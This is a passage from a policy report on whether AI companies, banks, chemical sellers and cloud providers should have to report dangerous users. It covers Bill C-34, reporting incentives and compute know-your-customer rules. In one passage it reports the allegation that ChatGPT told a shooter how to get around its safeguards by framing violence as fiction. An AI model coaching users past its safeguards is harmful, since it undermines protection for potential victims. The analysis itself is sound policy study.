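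This objection matters a good deal in a negligence case, where a court has to decide whether existing law already contains a duty, but much less to a legislature, which can create a duty without finding a special relationship. Giansante's comparison is with banking rules that legislatures created. Banks must flag transactions linked to money laundering or terrorist financing, even though they don't have the kind of relationship with customers that a therapist has with patients.

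Lior herself sees three difficulties. Even trained professionals predict violence poorly, and content moderators aren't clinicians. Many violent conversations name no victim, so it is unclear whom to warn. And, as with incident reporting, a duty that applies only once a company knows of a threat could encourage companies to monitor less.

She therefore proposes a narrow duty that applies only when an automated system has flagged a user and humans have reviewed the case. At first it would cover only the most serious and credible threats. The Tumbler Ridge account had been flagged and reviewed, but people inside OpenAI disagreed about whether it met the threat standard. If "credible" meant roughly what OpenAI took it to mean in June 2025, the duty would not have required OpenAI to report the account.

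The condition about human review would also let a company avoid the duty by employing fewer reviewers. Lior describes a lawsuit claiming that Google flagged a man's account 38 times over five weeks for sensitive content, without restricting it, before he took his own life. Under a similar rule for users who may harm themselves, Google's liability would depend on whether anyone had read the flags.

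Van Dort would take the decision away from the company. Providers would have to send a tipline any content that their algorithms flag as a serious threat. The tipline could consult an organisation of experts, who would decide whether to involve the police. This would relieve companies of a judgement they are poorly qualified to make and have commercial reasons to avoid. Van Dort concedes that the scheme might not resolve cases like Tumbler Ridge, where it isn't clear that a threat is credible and imminent, but it would at least require a report when the threat is clear.

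### Fiction, distress and missing context

Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University in British Columbia, opposes a legal duty to report. He argues that chatbots process a lot of violent language that is fictional, hypothetical or emotional, and that companies lack the personal and psychological context to tell when a user is serious. If the law penalised companies for not reporting, he argues, they would report too much. Police forces already short of time would have to deal with the excess, and people would stop trusting chatbots with private matters.

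The alleged conversations in the Tumbler Ridge case illustrate the first problem. Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had told the shooter how to get around its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026). If this is true, a reviewer would have seen what looked like a story, which supports Diab's view that the messages are ambiguous. But a company can't simply ignore fiction, because a user may use it to conceal a plan.

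Diab also notes that police and mental health professionals already knew a lot about the shooter, including mental health interventions and concerns about firearms, while OpenAI had only the conversations. He therefore looks for the failure in the mental health and crisis systems. But the same facts can equally support reporting. Only OpenAI could have brought the information together, by sharing the conversations, and messages that are ambiguous to a company may look much more serious to an officer who knows that the writer's household has had guns and a history of crises.

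Diab also objects to proposals for an independent body, because it would still depend on companies monitoring and interpreting private conversations on a large scale. This is true, but OpenAI already monitors conversations, and the voluntary protocols Diab prefers would depend on the same monitoring. The objection is strongest against a law that would make companies read more than they do now.

The effect on trust is harder to assess. Someone who fears a police visit might stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, and so never get its advice to seek help. A person with a real plan might switch to an open-weight model on a private machine, which no company monitors. Neither Diab nor his opponents have measured how often either would happen. Both risks already exist to some extent, because OpenAI has said that it refers some users to the police.

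### The arithmetic of rare plotters

Diab's worry about over-reporting is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a service has 100 million accounts, and 100 of them belong to people planning an attack. An automatic filter flags 90% of those accounts and 0.1% of the rest. Human reviewers then pass on 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones. These numbers are illustrative, since companies don't publish the real ones.

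| Stage | Real plotters | Other users | Share who are real plotters |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 100 | 99,999,900 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| After the filter | 90 | about 100,000 | about 1 in 1,100 |
| After human review | 81 | about 1,000 | about 1 in 13 |

Although the filter flags only 0.1% of innocent users, it produces more than a thousand false flags for each true one, because innocent users vastly outnumber plotters. Each stage multiplies the odds that a user is a plotter by the share of plotters it flags, divided by the share of innocent users it flags. This is 0.9 ÷ 0.001 = 900 for the filter and 0.9 ÷ 0.01 = 90 for human review, so together they multiply the odds by 81,000. The odds start at about one to a million and end at about 81 to 1,000, or roughly one plotter for every 12 innocent users.

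This result supports arguments both for and against reporting. Twelve of every thirteen people reported to the police would be innocent, but the police would receive fewer than 1,100 reports from a service with 100 million accounts, and these would include 81 of the 100 plotters. The company could also afford to review the flags, which would occupy about nine full-time employees if each flag took ten minutes to read and the flags arrived over a year. When the crime is mass murder, a police force might well accept one real case in thirteen if it began with a quiet check of its records, but a thousand mistakes would be a serious harm if it began by sending armed officers to the door. Van Dort mentions OpenAI's concern that police may visit people who have broken no law, and adds that a visit could frighten someone and make the situation worse.

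The answer depends heavily on the threshold for reporting. Suppose a heavy fine for missed cases makes reviewers report more readily, so that they pass on 98% of true flags and 10% of false ones. The police then receive 88 real cases and 10,000 false ones. They learn of seven more plotters but have to investigate 9,000 more innocent people. This is the over-reporting that Diab predicts, and a law that punishes only failure to report would encourage it. Similar duties in banking and other fields can show how common over-reporting is in practice.

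If companies had to send Van Dort's tipline everything their algorithms flagged, it would receive all 100,000 flags in the example, and its experts would have to review them instead of the company. They might do it better, but they would also see many more private conversations of innocent people.

Information that the company doesn't have can improve the odds more than a stricter reading of the same messages. Suppose police records contain a previous concern about violence or weapons for 30% of the real plotters and 1% of the innocent people in the reports. A search of those records would flag about 24 plotters and 10 innocent people. Most of the people flagged would be dangerous, but the search would miss 57 plotters. Innocent people with a history of mental illness or police contact would also be the most likely to be wrongly flagged.

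The example probably overstates the reviewers' accuracy. It assumes that they correct 99% of the filter's mistakes, but they read the same text that misled the filter, and a convincing murder story can fool both. The example also leaves out concealment. A plotter who splits questions across several accounts may never trigger the filter, and a report about an account with false details may not give the police a name. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI had the user's name, email and internet addresses for both accounts, according to the complaint, but a more careful user would have left less identifying information.

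### Reporting without a duty to search

Lawmakers can require a company to report what it already knows, or they can require it to search. American, European and Canadian law treat these two duties very differently.

Van Dort models a tipline on the American law on child sexual abuse material, 18 U.S.C. § 2258A. A provider that obtains actual knowledge of such material must report it as soon as reasonably possible to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a non-profit that forwards reports to the police. The largest providers can be fined up to $850,000 for a first failure to report. The law doesn't require providers to monitor their users or look for the material.

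One reason is the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches by the government. A private company that scans accounts for its own purposes generally doesn't need a warrant. If a statute forced it to scan them, a defendant could argue that the company was acting as the government's agent and that the search was unlawful. A court might then exclude the evidence, so the statute could make plotters harder to convict.

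The 2016 appeals court decision in *United States v. Ackerman* shows how the problem can arise at a tipline. AOL's filter matched one image attached to an email to a known image of abuse. AOL forwarded the email to the National Center, where an analyst opened it and looked at the other attachments too. The court held that the National Center was a government entity or agent, and that opening the email was a search. The ruling did not make AOL a government agent. A new expert body for violent threats could face the same challenge, especially if it opened conversations that nobody at the company had read. This is a legal reason for company staff to review flagged conversations before sending them on.

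Another American law, the Stored Communications Act, generally forbids providers from giving customers' communications to the government. Section 2702(b)(8) makes an exception if a provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury "requires disclosure without delay". The exception permits a company to report an imminent shooting, but it fits less well when a user seems to be in the early stages of making a biological weapon. Congress would probably need to add a wider exception if it wanted companies to report such cases.

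European Union law already requires some companies to report on suspicion. Under Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, hosting services, which store information that users provide, must promptly inform the authorities when they become aware of information giving rise to a suspicion of a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, even if the crime is only likely to happen. Article 8 forbids governments from imposing a general obligation to monitor users or actively look for illegal activity. Van Dort cites the European duty as a precedent and suggests that companies operating on both continents could adjust to an American version fairly easily. But it isn't settled whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service. If it does, Article 18 fills part of the gap that the AI Act leaves for users who are planning harm but haven't yet caused any.

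Both systems therefore leave most monitoring up to the company, which makes Lior's concern about incentives hard to fix. Requiring monitoring as well as reporting could address it, but Article 8 rules out a broad requirement to read private conversations, and American lawmakers avoided imposing one. LawAI's proposal that developers maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents would be safer if it covered stolen weights and runaway agents rather than everything users type.

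### Canada's Bill C-34

In response, the Canadian government introduced *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) on 10 June 2026. It would create a Digital Safety Commission and impose duties on large social media and chatbot services. The bill covers chatbots that are open to the public and can simulate a sustained human-like relationship, so it would not cover a private copy of a model.

If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to seriously hurt someone, the chatbot would have to immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available. The operator would also have to reduce the risk that its chatbot encourages violence.

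Section 17 of the bill requires the commission to publish guidelines on when a chatbot operator "should" notify the RCMP, but the bill does not require operators to tell the police. The guidelines would apply to content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This wording doesn't mention imminence, so it is broader than the threshold OpenAI used in 2025. In the illustrative example, a one-in-thirteen chance might be enough for reasonable suspicion but would hardly count as credible and imminent planning.

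Operators would also have to tell the commission how many police referrals they made and what criteria, "if any", they use for them. The phrase "if any" means an operator could have no criteria. Operators would have to publish most of this information, but could not publish the circumstances of particular referrals. The figures would still give outsiders some evidence about a practice on which almost no information is now public.

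The commission could make the rules stricter, because section 52 lets it require further measures for cases where a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone. A regulation might arguably require a call to the police, although the bill doesn't say so. The contrast with the word "should" in section 17 suggests that the bill's drafters had advice in mind.

Like the American and European laws, the bill does not make operators search for harmful content. Its one exception is for technology that stops people from uploading child sexual abuse material. The commission would have to consult the Privacy Commissioner and the RCMP before issuing the police guidelines. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on how the bill affects constitutional rights, lists protection against unreasonable search or seizure among the rights the bill engages.

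Critics think companies may go further than the bill requires. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that unclear obligations and large penalties give AI companies a strong incentive to be overcautious. Companies could then over-report even without a formal duty to report. Diab opposes such a duty, but told The Canadian Press that the bill and existing criminal law would together give police and prosecutors adequate tools. He was talking about chatbots that encourage violence. A company can prevent that by changing its product, without judging whether a user is dangerous.

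Bill C-34 is not yet law. After debate in October it went to the House of Commons heritage committee, which planned at least 16 hours of hearings starting the week of 16 November (Geist, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, 2026). Most of the controversy is about its proposed ban on social media accounts for children under 16, but the police provisions could also change, since the responsible minister told reporters on 1 December that he was open to "reasonable" amendments (Global News, *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says*). After the committee finishes, the bill must pass the House and then the Senate (CityNews, *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking*, 2026). The new regulator would then take about 18 months to set up (Global News, *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'*). Canadian guidelines on when to call the police are therefore unlikely before the middle of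 2028, and until then companies decide for themselves.

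## When does a duty to report produce useful warnings?

Banks, internet companies and sellers of certain chemicals already have to report suspicious customers or content. Their experience is the best available evidence of what a similar duty on AI companies would produce, although none of these industries closely resembles theirs.

### What happens to bank reports

An American bank must report a transaction if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect a link to money laundering or certain other crimes. Casinos, money-transfer firms and others have similar duties. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. FinCEN received 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the year to September 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, according to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR)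 Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives a lower count of 4.1 million for calendar year 2025, or more than 11,000 a day. Banks and credit unions filed just over half of those.

FinCEN's figures show how investigators use reports, but not what share of reports anyone followed up. The tax authority's criminal investigators searched the database in 94% of their cases, but only 11.7% of the investigations they opened began with a filing. Most of the time they already had a suspect and looked that person up. The FBI linked 15.1% of its active international terrorism investigations to filings, compared with 38.8% for complex financial crime. Some of these links mean little, because they include the automatic reports that banks file on cash transactions above $10,000, so a suspect who once deposited the cash from a car sale would count.

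An archive like this is useful to police who already know whom to search for. It is less useful against someone secretly using an AI model to prepare an attack, because police may have no reason to look for that person until somebody reports them.

In the Netherlands, firms report unusual transactions, and the national financial intelligence unit decides which are suspicious. It received 3,055,362 reports in 2025 and declared 92,043 transactions suspicious, about 3%, according to FIU-Nederland's *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026). Somebody has to sort through the other 97%, although the low share isn't necessarily a failure. The law deliberately sets a low threshold, and 60% of the reports didn't depend on a firm's own judgement.

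The cost to the firms is harder to establish. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) cites a FinCEN estimate that a compliance officer spends between half an hour and three hours on each suspicious activity report. At that rate, 4.8 million reports would occupy between about 1,300 and 8,000 full-time staff. These figures cover only filling in the form, and firms also need staff to monitor customers and investigate the alerts that don't lead to a report.

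The number of reports a participant files is also a poor measure of how useful its reports are. FinCEN analysed 67,540 reports on suspected human smuggling and found that money-services businesses had filed about 97% of them. Banks and similar institutions had filed about 3%, but Orrick (2026) notes that these covered 61% of the money involved, roughly $3 billion.

### How too many reports can hide the important ones

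Takáts built a model to explain why a stricter reporting regime can catch fewer criminals. In the model, a transaction is either laundering or legitimate. A bank can pay to check it and get a high or low signal, which is usually right. The bank then decides whether to file a report, which also costs money. The report only flags the transaction, because the bank can't pass on everything it knows about its customer.

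The agency then decides how hard to investigate. Each further increase in its chance of discovering the truth takes more work than the last. The bank pays a fine if the agency proves laundering that the bank did not report, but it pays no fine for reporting an innocent customer.

Consider a transaction with a low signal. The bank will report it anyway if

cost of a report < chance that it is laundering × chance that the agency finds out × fine

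The left side is fixed, so a large enough fine will always make the bank report, even if the transaction is very probably innocent.

Suppose there are 1,000 transactions, of which 100 are laundering, and the signal is right 90% of the time. The high signals then consist of 90 laundering transactions and 90 legitimate ones. The low signals consist of 10 laundering transactions and 810 legitimate ones. In Takáts's model, the agency's best effort is proportional to the probability that a transaction is laundering. If its chance of discovering the truth is 1.6 times that probability, the results are as follows:

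| Fine for a missed case | Transactions reported | Share that are laundering | Agency's chance of discovering the truth about a report | Laundering cases uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too low to make the bank look | 0 | – | – | 16 |
| Moderate | 180 | 1 in 2 | 80% | 72 |
| Very high | 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 16% | 16 |

With a moderate fine, the bank reports only high signals and the agency concentrates on them. With a very high fine, the bank reports everything, and the agency learns nothing from the reports. The number of cases uncovered falls from 72 to 16, partly because the agency spends less when it has no good leads. But even if it spent as much as before and spread the effort evenly, it would uncover only about 34 cases.

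The size of a moderate fine depends on the bank's costs. Suppose a report costs the bank $100 and looking at a transaction costs $20. A low-signal transaction has a 1.2% chance of being laundering, and the agency has about a 2% chance of finding out the truth about an unreported one, so the bank has roughly a 1 in 4,200 chance of being fined if it doesn't report the transaction. A fine above about $420,000 therefore makes it report everything. If the fine is below about $22,000, the bank prefers not to look at transactions at all. Between these amounts, it looks at them and reports only the high-signal ones.

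The collapse at $420,000 is sudden partly because there are only two signal levels. With many levels, the bank would lower its threshold gradually as the fine rose. Takáts analyses that case in an extension.

He finds that the fine should fall as the crime becomes more harmful. An agency that fears greater harm investigates more and is more likely to discover a case the bank missed, so the same fine puts more pressure on the bank to report. In the example, if the harm from laundering rose by a fifth, the ceiling would fall from $420,000 to $350,000. But lawmakers worried about AI catastrophes will probably want to set very large fines for failing to report. If the agency is already investigating hard, those fines could flood it with weak reports.

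Takáts suggests three remedies. A regulator could lower the fines, or promise a period without fines to banks with a good reporting record. It could also charge a fee for each report, so that a bank considers how its report takes attention away from others. In the example, a $100 fee would raise the ceiling to about $840,000, but it would also raise the minimum fine needed to make the bank look, to about $32,000. The fees are meant to discourage weak reports, so the regulator could return the money to the industry as a whole.

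A reporting fee would be risky under a wider duty to report AI misuse. A bank files thousands of reports and can treat the fee as a business expense, but a chip distributor or a small data-centre operator might have one suspicion in ten years, and a fee would give it another reason to keep quiet.

### Whether banks really cry wolf

Takáts's American evidence is consistent with his model but not strong. FinCEN's fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Reports by banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year after 2001, while prosecutions for laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. He argues that the amount of laundering stayed roughly constant. But the decline in prosecutions could have other causes, such as investigators moving to terrorism cases after September 2001, and he calls the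 evidence scattered.

Recent Dutch figures don't clearly show that additional reports dilute useful warnings. Reports rose from 2.3 million in 2023 to 3.1 million in 2025, while the number of transactions declared suspicious fell by about half, from 180,578 to 92,043. However, the Dutch justice ministry, the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (2025), explains that a single file in 2023 contained more than 50,000 suspicious transactions. Without that file, the fall would be under 30%. The number of reports was also unusually high in 2024, at almost 3.5 million, because the supervisor had told firms to report forms of fraud, including past cases. Some dilution may remain after accounting for these factors.

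In Italy, by contrast, on-site inspections led banks to file more reports, especially if the authority then took some action against the bank, and the increase wasn't limited to low-quality reports. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks' reports before and after inspections with those of banks that hadn't been inspected at the time. This comparison group makes the research design better than one that only tracks a national trend.

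Both findings can be right. A bank can learn what a good report looks like when an inspector reviews its files and asks why it failed to report an obvious case, whereas a fine after the event mainly leads it to report more. For AI, this suggests that a central inspector could improve the reports made under a general duty, even if the inspector seldom discovered misuse directly.

Takáts's result also depends on reports flagging a case without giving details. If reports contain details that an agency can search and rank, the weak ones do less damage. FinCEN counts almost 64 million searches of its data in fiscal 2025, so its users evidently don't read every report in order of arrival. An AI company could attach the whole conversation to a report so the agency could judge it directly. But that helps only if the agency has staff who can tell a dangerous question about a pathogen from an ordinary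 one, and it would send more private conversations to the government.

### Laws that reward not looking

In Takáts's model, a bank pays a fine if the agency discovers laundering the bank didn't report, whether or not it looked, so it has a reason to look. The American law on child sexual abuse material gives providers no such reason, because it requires a report only when they have actual knowledge.

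The same example with a fine of $100,000 shows the difference. A bank that never looks can expect to pay about $195 per transaction in fines. Looking at every transaction and reporting the high signals would cost it $38, plus about $20 in expected fines for the cases it still missed, so the bank looks. Under an actual-knowledge rule, a firm that never looks has no knowledge, and therefore no duty and no fine. Looking would still cost $38, so a firm that considered only the money would stop.

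Many companies search anyway, perhaps because they don't want such material on their services or fear the publicity. The CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). But those reports depend on companies choosing to search, as an episode in Europe showed.

In December 2020, an EU privacy rule took effect that barred online platforms from voluntarily scanning for child sexual abuse material. The American duty to report it hadn't changed. NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* records a fall of about 58% in reports concerning EU countries until a temporary exemption allowed scanning again. That exemption expired on 3 April 2026. NCMEC campaigns for more detection, so it isn't a neutral observer, but a drop this large is hard to explain unless much of what companies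 reported came from voluntary scanning.

A rise or fall in CyberTipline reports also does not show whether abuse has become more or less common, and NCMEC's *Data Insights* warns readers not to use the figures that way. Reports fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, partly because NCMEC began to bundle reports about the same viral content, according to the campaign group Fight the New Drug. The REPORT Act widened the duty to report to cover online enticement and child sex trafficking, and Our Rescue's *Children at Risk* (2025) says that NCMEC attributed much of the rise in such reports in early 2025 to this change.

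The Senate Judiciary Committee is investigating eight large technology companies, including Meta and Roblox, that together submitted about 17 million reports. Many of these reports lacked details essential for an investigation, according to a summary by the security news aggregator ThreatCluster. A law that only requires companies to submit a report encourages this, because a company can comply without including those details and leave the police to find out who and where the suspect is.

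AI companies already work under this law. According to the article *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, OpenAI has said that it reports every instance of such material it finds, including uploads and users' requests for it. So at least one frontier developer already has a process for sending reports about users to an outside body, though this content is much easier to recognise than a plan to cause harm.

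### Shops that sell explosive ingredients

Fertiliser, some acids and concentrated hydrogen peroxide have ordinary uses, but terrorists can make bombs from them. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) restricts the sale of such chemicals to the public and requires manufacturers, wholesalers, shops and online marketplaces to report suspicious transactions. It is the closest existing model for a general reporting duty on AI, because it applies to many kinds of business that are not experts in crime.

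The regulation lists signs of a suspicious transaction, such as a customer who can't explain what the chemical is for, wants an unusual quantity or combination, refuses to prove their identity, or insists on an odd method of payment such as a large amount of cash. Sellers must have reasonable procedures for detecting these signs. Once they consider a transaction suspicious, they have 24 hours to report it to a national contact point, even if the customer left without buying anything. Businesses must also report significant thefts and disappearances within 24 hours of noticing them.

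The last duty would transfer well to AI. An owner doesn't need to judge anyone's intentions to notice that a shipment of chips or a copy of a model's weights has gone missing, and can report the loss before anyone uses the chips or weights.

Nobody has yet shown how well these rules work. In an early report on the previous version, which took effect in 2013, the European Commission found it too soon to draw conclusions from the data on suspicious transactions. In 2020 it adopted a programme to monitor the current regulation, and from March to June 2025 it held a public consultation for an evaluation. The evaluation was still under way that November, according to the Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025). The Norwegian legal database Europalov records that the Commission also plans to revise the rules and may extend them to more chemicals.

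Counting attacks also wouldn't show whether the duty to report works. The same law restricts sales and requires reports, so either part could explain a fall in home-made bombs. And if a shop assistant's report stops an attack early, there may be little evidence that one was planned.

### What a reporting law has to settle

The three regimes make quite different choices on the main points:

| | Banks in the United States | Online providers in the United States | Sellers of explosives precursors in the EU |
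|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge required | Knows, suspects or has reason to suspect | Actual knowledge | Reasonable grounds for suspicion |
| Duty to look | Yes, through a monitoring programme | No | Yes, reasonable procedures |
| Deadline | Generally 30 days after detection | As soon as reasonably possible | 24 hours |
| Recipient | FinCEN | NCMEC, which forwards reports to the police | National contact point, usually in the police or interior ministry |
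| Penalty | Civil and criminal; over $1.3 billion in civil penalties in fiscal 2025 for all violations of the banking rules | Up to $850,000 for a first failure by the largest providers | Set by each member state |

The first two rows have to be consistent with each other. A "reason to suspect" standard without any duty to look leaves a company unsure how much it should have noticed. If the company has a duty to look but must report only what it actually knows, it could look and then avoid reaching a conclusion. The rule on chemicals avoids both problems by requiring procedures that suit the business, so a corner shop need not do as much as an online marketplace.

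The right reporting deadline depends on how fast the harm can happen. Thirty days gives a bank time to see a pattern in a customer's payments, but it would be far too long when an AI user describes a shooting planned for the weekend. For a project that takes months, a very short deadline might make providers report before they have checked the other accounts involved. A law could set a short deadline for danger to life and a longer one for other cases.

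The recipient has to be able to combine reports, because no single participant is likely to see a whole case. FinCEN can also send questions to financial institutions. It reports that in fiscal 2025 it passed on 1,065 requests from law enforcement about 6,883 suspects, and that institutions gave 64,259 positive responses. An AI authority with the same power could ask cloud companies whether any of them had rented machines to a named firm. Banks may also share information with each other to identify money laundering or terrorist activity, but only about 65,000 of the 4.8 million suspicious activity reports mentioned such sharing.

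Secrecy also affects how useful a report is. An American bank is not allowed to tell a customer that it has reported them, since the customer could move the money or destroy evidence. AI companies usually respond to misuse by banning the account, which alerts the user. The Tumbler Ridge shooter had a second account that OpenAI failed to catch. To help an investigation, a company might have to leave a suspect's account open and watch it closely, perhaps while blocking dangerous answers. Lawmakers would need to specify when this is allowed.

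Finally, a safe harbour protects those who report. American banks have broad protection from lawsuits by customers they report, even if the suspicion proves wrong. Without such protection, a cloud company that reported an innocent client could lose the client and then be successfully sued. But the protection also makes weak reports less risky to file. Combined with heavy fines for failing to report, it pushes a company towards reporting everything, so a wide safe harbour strengthens Takáts's argument for moderate fines. A sensible compromise is to protect only reports that are made in good faith and include the facts behind the suspicion.

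### How well the comparison fits AI

A bank transfer has an amount, a date, a sender and a recipient. Banks have spent decades studying the patterns that launderers leave, such as several deposits just under $10,000. FinCEN also publishes warnings about particular schemes, which banks use. In the analysis of human smuggling, money-services businesses based 59% of their reports partly on an unverifiable relationship between the sender and the recipient. AI companies have records of conversations, but these vary enormously, and there are very few confirmed cases of misuse to compare them with. A provider can match an image of abuse against a list of known illegal files, but AI companies can't check most requests this way.

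Less experience makes the signal less reliable. If the signal in the example from Takáts's model is right 80% of the time instead of 90%, the agency uncovers about 40 cases instead of 72 under a moderate fine. The fine at which the bank begins to report everything also drops, from $420,000 to about $86,000. A penalty that works fairly well for banks could therefore produce a flood of reports from AI companies, because they are less sure which users are innocent. Real plotters are also far rarer among AI users than the one in ten assumed here, so most reports would be false even with a good signal.

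The comparison with banks is more useful for understanding incentives. An AI company, like a bank, has customers it doesn't want to lose and spends its own money to protect strangers. The company will be tempted to report too much if the law punishes only missed cases, and to look less if the duty covers only misuse it actually knows about. Both temptations exist whether the evidence is a payment or a conversation. Criminals also respond to reporting rules in similar ways. A launderer may split a deposit to stay under $10,000, and a developer may split a training run among cloud companies to stay under a reporting threshold.

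American banking law requires two kinds of report. Banks must automatically report large cash transactions, a rule that is easy to enforce but also easy to evade by splitting a transaction into smaller ones. They must also report suspicious activity, which the law leaves deliberately vague so that launderers can't learn exactly what will trigger a report. An AI law could likewise require automatic reports of very large computing jobs, along with reports of any signs that someone has split a job to avoid the automatic report. Such a law would give less warning of misuse that needs little computing power, because the signs of that misuse are mostly in the text users exchange with the model.

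The shortage of confirmed cases might ease if the authority told companies which of their reports proved right. FinCEN runs a voluntary partnership with banks and police partly for this purpose, and calls it a critical feedback loop. For AI, it would make sense to start with low penalties and a short list of warning signs, and raise the penalties only once companies had enough confirmed cases to learn from. If lawmakers began with large fines, companies would have to guess what misuse looks like, and the authority would have trouble finding the real cases among their guesses.

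## What can cloud and chip companies see and be made to report?

A cloud company's billing and hardware records can often show how large a customer's project is, but seldom whether it is legal.

### What the records show

Cloud companies bill for chips by the hour, so they can calculate how much computation a customer has used. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and runs them at 40% of full speed. The chips together perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so they would reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's and New York's laws, after about 290 days.

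It is harder to tell what kind of work the chips are doing. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, suggest starting with the type of cluster, how its chips are networked and the hours used. These tend to differ by purpose, and customers generally specify them when they order. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange data constantly and work at a fairly steady rate for weeks. A public chatbot exchanges data with many outside users, and its load and power use rise and fall over the day with their activity.

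But Egan and Heim warn that the purpose isn't always clear, because training and inference can both need a lot of compute. Newer training methods blur the difference further because they include inference. The model generates many answers during training and learns from their scores.

It is even harder to tell from the records whether the work is lawful. A customer designing a medicine and a customer designing a nerve agent could rent identical clusters for the same month and receive matching invoices. Some cloud companies also sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to look at the customer's data. Most proposed rules start with checking who the customer is, because that is much easier.

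### The know-your-customer proposal

Know-your-customer rules require a business to verify its customers' identities and watch for signs of concealment. Microsoft had already called for such rules in AI, and in 2023 Egan and Heim proposed a detailed scheme. Their scheme would apply only above a threshold of total computation, initially about the amount used to train leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.

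Before a customer crossed the threshold, the provider would collect proof of incorporation, the names of directors, and the identity of every beneficial owner, meaning anyone who really controls the company or owns at least a quarter of it. It would check these details against government registers and ask broadly what the compute was for. It would then monitor the customer's use and report customers that matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Possible signs include:

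- an owner or company on an American sanctions or export-control list
- an unclear source of funding
- large flows of data to or from a country of concern
- a request for much more compute than today's leading models need

The provider would also keep records of everyone it had served or refused, and deny compute to customers whom the rules excluded.

In their 2024 paper, Heim and colleagues divided the provider's work into four roles: protecting models from theft, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing the rules. Enforcement might mean refusing compute to an unlicensed developer or shutting down a system that behaved like a computer worm. They also wanted the rules to cover domestic customers and firms that use their own data centres, so that an AI company couldn't escape them by claiming to have no customers. But such a firm would be reporting on itself without independent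 oversight.

A more basic limit of the scheme is that many of its warning signs concern links to a hostile country, so a domestic plotter with ordinary funding would show few of them. Egan and Heim also acknowledged that some smaller models already raised concerns about biological and chemical weapons without massive amounts of compute, but they thought a lower threshold would collect too much information to be useful. However, checking that each customer is a real legal entity could stop a rogue AI agent from renting machines, a possibility they raised in a footnote three years before the attack on Hugging Face.

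### The 2024 rule for cloud companies

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, proposed part of this scheme within months. Its *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required American companies that rent out computing infrastructure to verify their foreign customers' identities. Foreign resellers would have had to follow the rule too, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Each American provider would have needed a written programme for identifying customers, as JD Supra's *BIS Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* (2024) explains.

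A provider would also have had to report any transaction with a foreign person if it had "knowledge" that the transaction could result in training a large AI model useful for malicious cyber activity. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* notes that "knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, which the government could infer from wilful blindness. This standard would have been stricter than the actual-knowledge standard for child sexual abuse material, because a provider couldn't have avoided the duty by deliberately ignoring obvious signs. According to Arnold & Porter (2024), the Secretary of Commerce could have exempted some providers, or imposed prohibitions and conditions on customers from certain foreign jurisdictions.

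The proposal was based on two executive orders, President Trump's from January 2021 and President Biden's from October 2023. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, lists the rule as not finalised, based on a copy from March 2025. Even if it had taken effect, the rule would have done little about domestic customers or foreigners who convincingly posed as them.

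### Renting chips abroad

Commerce has since approached the problem through its controls on chip exports. American rules stopped companies headquartered in China from buying the most advanced chips, but they could apparently still rent them in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly named among the top ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

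The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, restricts this practice. A seller needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that will provide a significant amount of compute to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. An overseas data centre that takes on such customers only after the chips arrive must obtain the licence itself.

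"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, released in 2022, reach that threshold. At 40% of full speed, those chips would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so this rule covers far smaller clusters than the laws on frontier models do.

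In 2025, the bureau published guidance on warning signs that somebody might divert chips to a forbidden buyer. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the bureau now also expects a seller to obtain and keep records of a data centre's checks on its own customers, including who owns those customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the new rule treats that as another warning sign, which the seller must resolve before going ahead. A seller therefore gains little by not asking questions, unlike under laws that apply only to what a company already knows.

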